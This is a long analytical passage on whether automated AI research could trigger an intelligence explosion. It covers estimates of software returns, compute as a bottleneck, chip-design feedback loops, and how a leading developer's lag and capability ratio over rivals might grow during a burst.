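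These studies mostly measure how little computation a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. They leave out new abilities and most improvements made after the main training run, so Eth and Davidson raised their best guess for AI software to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a developer with a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had more chips for experiments every year. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes 29% less time. Eth and Davidson judged a software-driven explosion "at least decently likely" but gave no percentage.

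Davidson and Thomas Houlden narrowed this down a few months later in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) by adjusting the image-recognition figure step by step.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (image recognition) | 1.4 |
| Up, because better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Up, for improvements after the main training run | 4 |
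| Down, because compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Down, because no larger machines arrive for which to invent new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Down, because returns get worse as software improves | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are judgment calls, and together they nearly cancel out. Dropping the third row and keeping the rest in proportion would give a result of about 0.8, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at all.

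### How large the burst could be

Davidson and Houlden then simulate what happens after full automation. They assume that AI replaces each of a company's researchers with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while the company's stock of chips stays the same. This multiplies research labour by 900, but they expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast at first, with a median of 8, because the copies would get in each other's way and have to share the same chips for experiments. Surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model had suggested a speed-up of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure partly because earlier, weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

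Crowding and shared chips also weaken the acceleration. In this model, doubling the workforce raises the pace of research by only about 23%. Each doubling of efficiency now takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, where p measures how much extra workers help and has a median of 0.3. Progress still accelerates only if r is above 1, but at r = 1.2 each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last instead of 11%. After ten doublings, which multiply efficiency by a thousand, the next would still take about 70% as long as the first.

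Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from their ranges. More than three years of AI progress fitted into less than one year in about 60% of the runs, and more than ten years did in about 20%. Three years fitted into four months in about 40% of the runs. A year of progress here means a year of total progress at recent rates, from chips and software together. Software supplied about half of that, so three years of total progress in one year means about six years of software progress in one year. Three years is the gap between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT.

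The paper calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and expresses little faith in the specific numbers. The forecasts apply only once AI has automated research completely, and they assume that nobody pauses for safety tests or legal advice. Someone who doubts that full automation is coming soon can accept the 60% estimate and still expect no such burst this decade.

### What brings the acceleration to an end

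There is a limit to what software can achieve on any fixed stock of chips. For example, no program could make a pocket calculator think at an expert level. As software approaches the limit, r must fall towards zero.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to this limit by comparing AI with people. They put the computation in a human lifetime of learning at about 10^24 operations and assume that the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 to train. On these figures, AI training could become roughly 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. They think the limit is further off than that, since people learn from little data, much of it irrelevant to their jobs, and brains have biological constraints that computers don't. They therefore allow for improvement by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16, which is the least certain number in the model. They acknowledge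 that the largest documented gain of this kind is about a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a system like GPT-2.

In the model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of those doublings. Progress then continues for a long time, but more and more slowly. With the median values, the eightfold jump at the start adds much more speed than the later acceleration.

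Acceleration could also stop before AI progress nears its ultimate limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) predicts that AI will help with some parts of model-building more than others, which would produce "growth spurts". For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double that use. AI might also greatly improve one necessary process but barely change another, which would then account for nearly all the cost.

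Training time could also slow progress, because frontier training runs take months and each new generation of AI researchers must be trained before it can start work. Eth and Davidson reply that a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. If training became 30 times more efficient, a two-month run could take a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. They conclude that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. Their argument requires efficiency to rise fast enough to allow both shorter runs and more effective compute.

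### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and eight other economists test whether the loop could already sustain itself without more staff or chips, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration". Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the returns to research are about 1, meaning that efficiency rises roughly in proportion to inputs. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research roughly 15% more productive.

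Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain was at most 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, compounded. Passing the test would have taken about a twelvefold gain, which Anthropic's staff claimed only in the later Slack polls, with a more advanced model.

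The conclusion depends heavily on the estimates used. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. Using tenfold instead of threefold roughly doubles the returns to research, which lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, below the 9% estimate. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, so research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold.

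The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the gain over those 8 would have been about 17% a point, and the loop would have passed the test. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is getting stronger and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming.

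It may be hard to tell when the loop passes the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a "reproduction number", a term from the study of epidemics. The effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and die away if it is below 1. A number slightly above 1 would make little visible difference for some time. Progress can also be rapid with a number below 1, for example because research was very productive to begin with. The doubling at Anthropic is compatible with a number above or below 1.

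### Why researchers disagree

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Eleven researchers mentioned limits on computing power, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

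Researchers at frontier companies tended to see a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One company researcher said that colleagues had watched past objections "turn out to be false", and some of the more sceptical participants said that companies exaggerate to please investors. The sample was small and not random, so its proportions are weak evidence about the whole field. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, just before the period in which METR found faster progress at Anthropic.

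Experiments give some support to the doubt about ideas. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help with a harvest, and notes the common complaint that they pick only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster, and people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1%, much of it on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models a version that was already highly optimised, with a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. If this is typical, automated research could bring a quick gain in neglected areas and then slow down.

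Cunningham and colleagues report some evidence on the other side, from an Anthropic comparison of how well people and Claude make research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the comparison concerns the kind of judgment that sceptics expect to stay human.

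More data may not settle whether automated research will make AI progress accelerate. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where participants disagreed about whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. Some pictured AI taking over an ever larger share of research until nothing limited progress. Others expected the remaining human tasks to determine its speed, or thought that progress would keep creating new kinds of work that only people could do.

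Each camp could explain away evidence against its view. When AI struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, believers in fast progress blamed poor tools, which they expected developers to fix soon. When AI took over more research tasks, sceptics replied that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be difficult either to detect in advance or to rule out. A government that waits for proof before acting to prevent lock-in may therefore not get it until the acceleration has begun.

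### What the lock-in argument needs

The argument doesn't require progress to accelerate without end, or even strictly require r to be above 1. In Davidson and Houlden's median estimate, software efficiency starts out doubling eight times as fast as its recent rate of once every three months. If r is 0.8, each doubling then takes about 5% longer than the last. Without accounting for the ceiling, the company would still get about 19 doublings in the first year, compared with the usual four. In the terms of their forecasts, that is more than two years of AI progress in one year, even though progress slows throughout.

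The size of the initial jump therefore matters at least as much as r. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, Eth and Davidson calculate that software would become about 30 times better in the first year, which they think roughly matches recent progress from chips and software combined. That improvement would make up for the lost growth in chips if chips stopped improving, but it would not make a company progress much faster than before.

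How long the burst has to last to support the lock-in argument depends on how far behind the followers are. Suppose a follower automates its research six months after the leader, and both run into the same software limits. If the leader's burst is over within four months, its advantage is largest from then until the follower's burst begins, and shrinks as the follower reaches the same limits. A brief burst supports the argument only if the leader does something while it is ahead that the follower cannot later undo. If the burst continues for years, the leader has more time to act, but so do governments and rivals that want to stop it.

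The gains also have to reach beyond AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term AI progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow areas where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, than across all of AI's abilities. Some participants at Toner and colleagues' workshop likewise expected AI to need new data, or slow trial and error in the physical world, before it could transform other fields. If so, a company could have AI that is better at AI research than any before it, yet for a while gain little influence over factories, armies or elections.

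## Computing power as a limit, and who holds it

The best-known objection to a software feedback loop is that it would be limited by the chips a developer already has. Researchers can rarely tell in advance whether a new training method is better, so they have to train models with and without it, and every comparison uses compute. A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers could choose its experiments more carefully and stop the hopeless ones early, but its chips would still limit how many it could run. Past some point, extra researchers would just be waiting for compute, and progress would slow down again because ideas get harder to find.

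### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists have a standard formula for inputs that can partly replace each other, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Applied to AI research, it reads

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, human or AI. All three are multiples of today's level, so they start at 1. The weight α measures how much compute matters at the start, and ρ determines how easily labour can replace it. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of either one caps the pace of progress, however much the other grows.

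When the elasticity σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With K fixed at 1, the pace then has a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). If the weights are equal (α = 0.5), an elasticity of 0.5 gives ρ = −1 and a ceiling of 2, so even an infinite number of perfect researchers could at most double the pace. An elasticity of about 0.83 gives ρ = −0.2 and a ceiling of 2^5, or 32.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up from 10 times the labour | From 1,000 times | From unlimited labour |
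|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Davidson and Houlden expected a 900-fold increase in labour to speed up software progress eightfold. For the same increase, the formula gives a speed-up of about tenfold at an elasticity of 0.83, but only twofold at 0.5.

Epoch AI once used an elasticity of 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would soon fizzle out, according to Tom Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Estimates for the wider economy imply ceilings from about 2 to about 100.

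These ceilings also depend on the equal weights, which Davidson assumes for convenience. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company minimizing its costs will spend on each input in proportion to its weight, and they cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. If compute accounts for the other two thirds, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.83 falls from 32 to about 8.

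### What four companies' spending suggests

Because factories are a poor guide to AI research, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from AI companies. The data cover wages, headcount, chip prices and compute for DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. There are 27 observations, one for each company and year. The method relies on how companies respond to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can replace one with the other will buy much more compute per employee, while a company that needs them in fixed proportions will barely change the mix.

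Compute got much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose by even more. The resulting elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

Because small tests can mislead, Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that researchers need a certain number of experiments close in size to the largest models. Frontier models grew so fast that the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still shifted their spending from staff towards experiments, as they would if extra staff could not replace experiments. This version gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

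Allowing for the size of frontier models changed the estimate completely. This is one reason to favour the second version, because the adjustment should have made no difference if raw compute were the right input.

The data are too weak to settle the matter, though. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than the one to three that Whitfill and Wu assumed.

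The first estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way, it fell to 0.89, just inside the range of complements. (With equal weights that would put the ceiling above 300, which is high enough to make little difference for a long time.)

### Replies to the objection

Davidson doubts that elasticity estimates from the wider economy tell us much about AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas a software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of adding workers, but not the effect of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. Most also cover only short periods. Over longer periods, firms reorganise around whichever input is plentiful, and the elasticity moves closer to 1. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise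 their work in days or weeks.

Davidson also denies that the number of experiments is fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer, following Whitfill and Wu's second version, that only near-frontier experiments count, and that these don't come to need less computing power because the frontier keeps moving. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen a good deal over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

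His last major argument is that the implied ceilings are implausibly low, and he includes any ceiling below 10. With unlimited researchers, a company could tune every part of its software, learn more from small experiments and look for methods that need few experiments. The argument rests on his own judgment and on conversations with AI researchers, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks that research is limited by the capacity to test ideas rather than by the supply of good ones.

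Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. In that range, computing power would limit progress only a little at first but a great deal later. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold, about five years of growth at recent rates, in under a year without new hardware.

### Whether better algorithms need more chips

A later study weakens Davidson's point about the past ten years. Researchers had estimated that algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain. They removed well-known improvements from a small model and found that, together, these had made it less than ten times as efficient. Other improvements described in the literature added less than another factor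 of ten.

They attribute most of the rest to changes that help more as compute grows. The biggest was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which today's language models use. In their experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. This switch and a better balance between model size and training data together account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

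If they are right, some of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas came from larger training runs, which increased the benefits of existing ideas. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would lose that source of progress. But their conclusion is extrapolated from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, assumes that the rate of algorithmic progress is the same at every scale, because its data were too sparse to test this.

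Researchers had not resolved the question by autumn 2026. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute mixed. The group includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who presumably know more about this than outsiders. They conclude that a software explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, and that nobody knows whether they do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could find out by giving its teams random amounts of staff and compute. A simpler method would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

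*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a model in which a software explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. For an explosion to occur, AI must take over new research tasks fast enough. It must also get more work out of each chip fast enough on the tasks it already does, because otherwise a fixed number of chips would have to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli's central estimates put the returns on efficiency at 1.07, barely above the break-even value of 1. But the chips in this model only run AI researchers. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the compute for experiments and training, so the 49% does not take the main objection into account.

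### Why a limit on compute can strengthen a leader

A limit on compute slows the leader down, which gives others more time to respond. It also makes leading depend more on having data centres, which a follower cannot copy the way it can copy a method from a published paper, a former employee or a stolen file.

Suppose one company has 100 times today's research labour, because its AI researchers are excellent, and today's stock of chips. Its rival has 10 times today's labour and twice today's chips. If labour and chips have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the rival's research goes about 1.7 times as fast. At an elasticity of 1, the company with the better AI researchers goes more than twice as fast. So the more tightly compute limits research, the more a lead in chips matters relative to a lead in software.

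Chips would still matter even if labour could easily replace experiments, because automated researchers run on chips too. A follower with all of the leader's software but a tenth of its chips could run only a tenth as many automated researchers and experiments. Gundlach and colleagues add that if the best algorithms help most at large scale, a follower with few chips also gains less from copying them.

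The more chips determine who leads, the more the automation of research looks like a tipping point, and the less like a critical juncture.

### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

If software alone cannot sustain rapid progress, AI might still speed up the supply of chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe a feedback loop in chip technology, in which AI designs better chips, and another in chip production, in which AI and robots build more of them. They expect AI to automate software research first, because it happens entirely on computers and developers have all the data on their own work. Chip research is more varied and depends on craft knowledge that specialists pass on to apprentices. Chip production also needs capable robots.

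They combine these loops into three types of explosion. Their percentages are rough guesses that leave out regulation and conflict.

| Type | What AI has to improve | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software only | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | Owners of existing chips and algorithms, most likely in the US |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months, to make the new chips | About 75% | The same owners, with influence for chip-industry countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
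| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | Years, to build factories | About 90% | Also the owners of mines, power and industry, including in China and the Gulf states |

Power is most concentrated in a software explosion, possibly in a single company, because that company would need nothing from outside. The other types need the cooperation of progressively more firms and countries. The compute objection is a reason to think a software explosion is less likely and the slower types relatively more likely. In the slower types, it is harder for one developer to get far ahead of everyone else.

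A sceptic of the scheme might say that this offers little reassurance about lock-in, since owning one step of the supply chain helps a country only if it is in a position to refuse the leader. A government that relies on the United States for its defence may find that difficult. A full-stack explosion could also end with a larger gap than a software explosion, because it has more room for growth. Davidson and colleagues estimate that effective compute could grow by about 12 orders of magnitude from software, 6 more from chip technology and 5 more from chip production on Earth. The country that wins that race would own the factories as well as the algorithms. Davidson and colleagues think authoritarian states may have an advantage in the race, since they can expand industry quickly and may save more of their income.

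Their "bumpy scenario" is the hardest case for the first developer. A burst of software progress multiplies effective compute by about a thousand and then slows, and further progress has to wait for more chips and factories. If the leader has not made its advantage durable by then, a follower with more industrial capacity could overtake it.

### Where the chips are

Davidson and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that most AI compute was in the United States, as were most frontier developers. The distribution of compute can change quickly, because the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. At that rate, the chips that existed in March 2025 make up about a seventh of the capacity in November 2026. The location of new data centres therefore matters much more than that of old ones, and local politics affects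 it. Opposition from residents stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The developer with the best models does not always own the chips it uses. Whitfill and Wu matched each company in their data to a cloud provider, such as Microsoft for OpenAI. A developer that rents its compute could lead in research and still depend on its cloud provider to continue. Cloud providers in turn depend on Nvidia, which sells a huge share of the world's AI chips. Large companies are trying to escape this dependence. Google has its own chips for training and running models, and Amazon and Microsoft also have their own designs, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it wanted to build a chip-design team.

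Governments can use the same dependence against rival countries. In October 2022, the United States began restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has since both tightened and loosened the rules. The case for such export controls is strongest if compute limits research, because stolen or published methods then do less to help a country without chips. If capacity elsewhere keeps doubling every seven months, a country that could neither buy nor make new chips would lose half its share of the total in that time. China makes some of its own AI chips, so its share would fall more slowly. Controls also give it a reason to build a complete supply chain, which would be a great advantage in a full-stack explosion.

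### AI that helps to design chips

The chip technology loop has already begun in a weak form. OpenAI reported that its models sped up parts of the work on its first in-house chip, Jalapeño, which runs trained models. It also reported that it and the chip company Broadcom went from starting the design to final manufacturing plans in nine months.

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* that its models had optimised circuits in Jalapeño and improved the designs of small processors based on RISC-V, an open standard. OpenAI had also worked with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* reports gains of up to 14% for circuits in AMD's next flagship chip, on a measure that combines power use, performance and area. OpenAI claimed that its models had helped to cut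 a year of conventional design work to less than five months. These are the company's own figures about its own product. It did not say whether the models were ordinary versions or specially trained.

A gain of 14% is small compared with the growth in the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that world computing capacity grows by that much in about six weeks. Faster design may matter more, because it lets a developer fit chips to its newest models. Jalapeño cannot replace Nvidia's chips for training, as Axios notes, but it could run automated AI researchers. In Tadepalli's model, the work each chip can do is the more likely bottleneck.

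Faster design, however, shortens only one part of the loop. OpenAI had working samples of Jalapeño by June 2026 but expected only small deployments around the end of the year and a wider rollout in 2027.

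## Whether the first developer's lead grows

A developer's lead can be measured as a time lag, which is how long after the leader the follower reaches the same capability, or as a capability ratio, which is how many times more effective compute the leader's best system has on a given date. Systems four months apart are nearly alike when progress is slow but can be a generation apart when it is fast, so the ratio can rise while the lag stays the same. A rising ratio therefore doesn't establish that the follower could never catch up, though people who argue that a lead compounds often draw that conclusion from it.

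### The same four months at different speeds

If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, then

capability ratio = (yearly growth factor)^(lag in years)

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a little below the recent rate, a leader four months ahead has 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, times as much of it as the follower. If the leader fits three years of progress into one, its effective compute grows a thousandfold that year, and the same four-month lead gives it 10 times as much as the follower. With ten years of progress in one, it has about 2,150 times as much.

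| Time lag | Ordinary pace | Three years of progress in one | Ten years of progress in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 10 | 2,150 |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 56 | 680,000 |
| 9 months | 5.6 | 178 | 32 million |

A few months' difference in the length of a lead matters little at the ordinary pace of progress but greatly during a burst. *AI 2027*, a scenario of the near future, places the leading company's rivals three to nine months behind it. If three years of progress happened in one, a lead in that range would put the company ahead by a factor of about 6 to 178.

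The last column is an extreme case, which had a chance of about 20% in Forethought's simulations once AI research is fully automated. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast, in the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of Situational Awareness, is much smaller, although it sounds the same. He expected automated researchers to fit a decade of algorithmic progress, which he put at a factor of 100,000, into a year or less. If that took a full year, a four-month lag would become a ratio of about 46.

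According to Davidson and colleagues, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has in recent years produced roughly one step in capability like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If this continues to hold, a ratio of 10 corresponds to a third of such a step, and a ratio of 2,150 to slightly more than one.

The increase in the ratio is also temporary. Suppose the leader goes through a one-year burst that produces three years of progress, and the follower goes through an identical burst four months later. The ratio climbs from 2.2 to 10 during the first four months, while the follower is still moving at the ordinary pace, and stays at 10 for the next eight, while both are moving fast. Then the leader returns to the ordinary pace, and within four months the ratio is back to 2.2. If the leader had instead hit a hard limit on software and stopped, the ratio would have fallen to 1. The lag stays at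 four months throughout, because the follower reaches each point four months after the leader.

Lock-in still depends on what the leader does with its head start, and the leader has each new ability to itself for only four months. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new frontier model takes about three months, so the head start allows for little more than one full training run. But the leader also has the better system on every date for well over a year. This kind of lead helps most if the leader can use its better systems against someone with weaker ones, and less if all that matters is having a certain ability.

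### How the lag itself could lengthen

The example assumes that the follower speeds up as soon as it reaches the point where the leader did. If it continued at the ordinary pace, it would need another 28 months to reach the leader's position at the end of the burst. The lag grows only if something keeps the follower slower than the leader was at the same stage.

#### Keeping the best models inside

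A company could keep its best model for its own researchers and sell outsiders a weaker one. The effect on its lead depends on how much the private model helps. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was speeding up overall progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.2. If only the leader had that speedup, it would gain 2.4 months on its rivals each year. With the doubling that METR found in the autumn, it would gain 12 months each year. Both figures overstate the effect, because rivals have AI tools too.

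Whitfill, one of the economists behind the study of four companies' spending, doubts that self-improvement favours the leader. If OpenAI used GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8, a rival could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without having paid to develop the earlier models. People who replied to him pointed out that OpenAI could keep GPT-8 to itself or limit how much access outsiders can buy. His argument therefore applies only to models that developers release.

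No public index tracks the gap between internal and released models. Some of the unreleased Anthropic models in METR's November assessment had finished training as early as July, so a company can evidently hold a finished model for weeks and perhaps months. Anthropic's Mythos allows a rough estimate of the gap. When Todd wrote, Anthropic had announced Mythos but not fully released it. Outsiders put its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at about 161, which Todd had heard was slightly too high. In Epoch AI's table, the first generally available Anthropic model to reach that level is Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, about two months after Mythos was announced. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3, on 23 April, so Anthropic's rivals could buy a model of about the same general ability within weeks. Mythos may have been further ahead at research, since Anthropic's own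 version of the index, which Todd thinks contains more coding tasks for agents, showed about six months of progress in two months.

A company that withholds a model gives up sales, and it also loses customers if a competitor is selling something nearly as good. Withholding would make the most sense for a company whose internal system was far better than anything on the market, or one that already had all the money it could spend on chips.

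#### Turning revenue into compute

A better model brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to produce the next model. Todd's figures show that this loop can be powerful, but in his example it helped the follower. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. At those rates, a company with a third of its rival's revenue catches up in about a year, and by spring 2026 Anthropic had caught up.

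Money also buys less when everyone wants the same chips. Todd reports that the price of renting compute rose 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in early 2026, which he thought could not last because there was too little compute to serve the customers. In a shortage, a company that signed compute contracts early may do better than the one with the best model.

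*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models when one bloc of countries' head start over another grows and when it fades. The leader's advantages in technology and in deployment (how widely its economy uses AI) both fade as the follower catches up. But wide deployment produces experience that improves the technology, and better technology encourages wider deployment. If hardware is plentiful and a technology lead doesn't directly reinforce itself, the gap grows when the product of these two effects' strengths exceeds the product of the two rates of fading. In one illustration, both effects have a strength of 0.9 and both advantages fade at a rate of 0.2 a year, so the gap grows because 0.81 is far more than 0.04. If hardware is scarce, the leader can still widen the gap by spending its extra income on more hardware.

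Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with values drawn from very wide ranges. The gap closed in about 20% of the runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years in 39% to 62% of the runs, depending on the assumptions. Lengthening the head start from three months to two years widened the final gap but hardly changed how often it closed.

Sytsma doesn't offer these shares as probabilities, and they depend heavily on one input. In 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, that input made the technology lead feed itself, as it would if better AI sped up the leader's own research. He drew the input uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, and any value above zero makes the lead feed itself, so about five runs in eight began that way. The top of the range rests on an assumption, made "for simplicity", that a quarter of the leader's extra software speed stays out of the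 follower's reach. The model is useful for showing what follows if a lead feeds itself, but it leaves open whether one would. Spending on hardware produced nearly all the other 4% of hundredfold gaps, which suggests that chips are the most likely way for a lead to grow without an intelligence explosion.

#### Attracting staff and learning from private data

Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that a shortage of talent holds AI companies back, which is why they offer top researchers pay packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The leader can also attract researchers with the best models and the most chips. But a rich follower can offer the leader's staff the same pay, and those who move bring what they know with them. Human talent also matters less as AI takes over more of the research, so this advantage should be weakest when it matters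 most to the lock-in argument. This would not hold if people kept supplying the main ideas for a long period.

Private data could become more important over the same period. A frontier company has records of its experiments, including unpublished failures, and can train its AI researchers on them. Aschenbrenner describes an intern at a frontier company who kept suggesting experiments whose results a senior researcher said he could already predict. An AI system that had studied every experiment in the company's history might have similar intuitions, and every copy could share them. A company with more of these records would then waste less compute.

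The evidence for this mechanism is thin. Aschenbrenner repeats a question from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to progress at the frontier if more research effort is so valuable. Private knowledge is one possible answer, but academics also have far fewer chips, and the observation fits both explanations. Old experiments may also lose much of their value when methods change, so a follower that found a better approach might have little use for the leader's old results.

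### Why rivals might speed up as well

*Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, makes an argument close to Hanson's side of the 2008 debate. It argues that before anyone builds an AI that can transform research by itself, somebody will build one that is slightly worse but still extremely useful, and companies will sell it and use it. By the time the better system arrives, the whole field will already be moving fast, and the system's developer will face rivals whose tools are almost as good. Christiano called this a slow takeoff, but he still expected the world to change quickly, with world output doubling within four years before it first doubled within one.

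Christiano relies partly on history. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with a graph of British economic output that shows the Industrial Revolution as part of a smooth exponential curve. Yudkowsky has long pointed to human evolution as a counterexample, because people built a civilisation with brains not so different from those of chimpanzees. Even if total output grows smoothly, one company or country can pull away from the others, as Britain did for a time. Christiano's case against a runaway leader therefore also depends on rivals being able to get tools nearly as good as the leader's.

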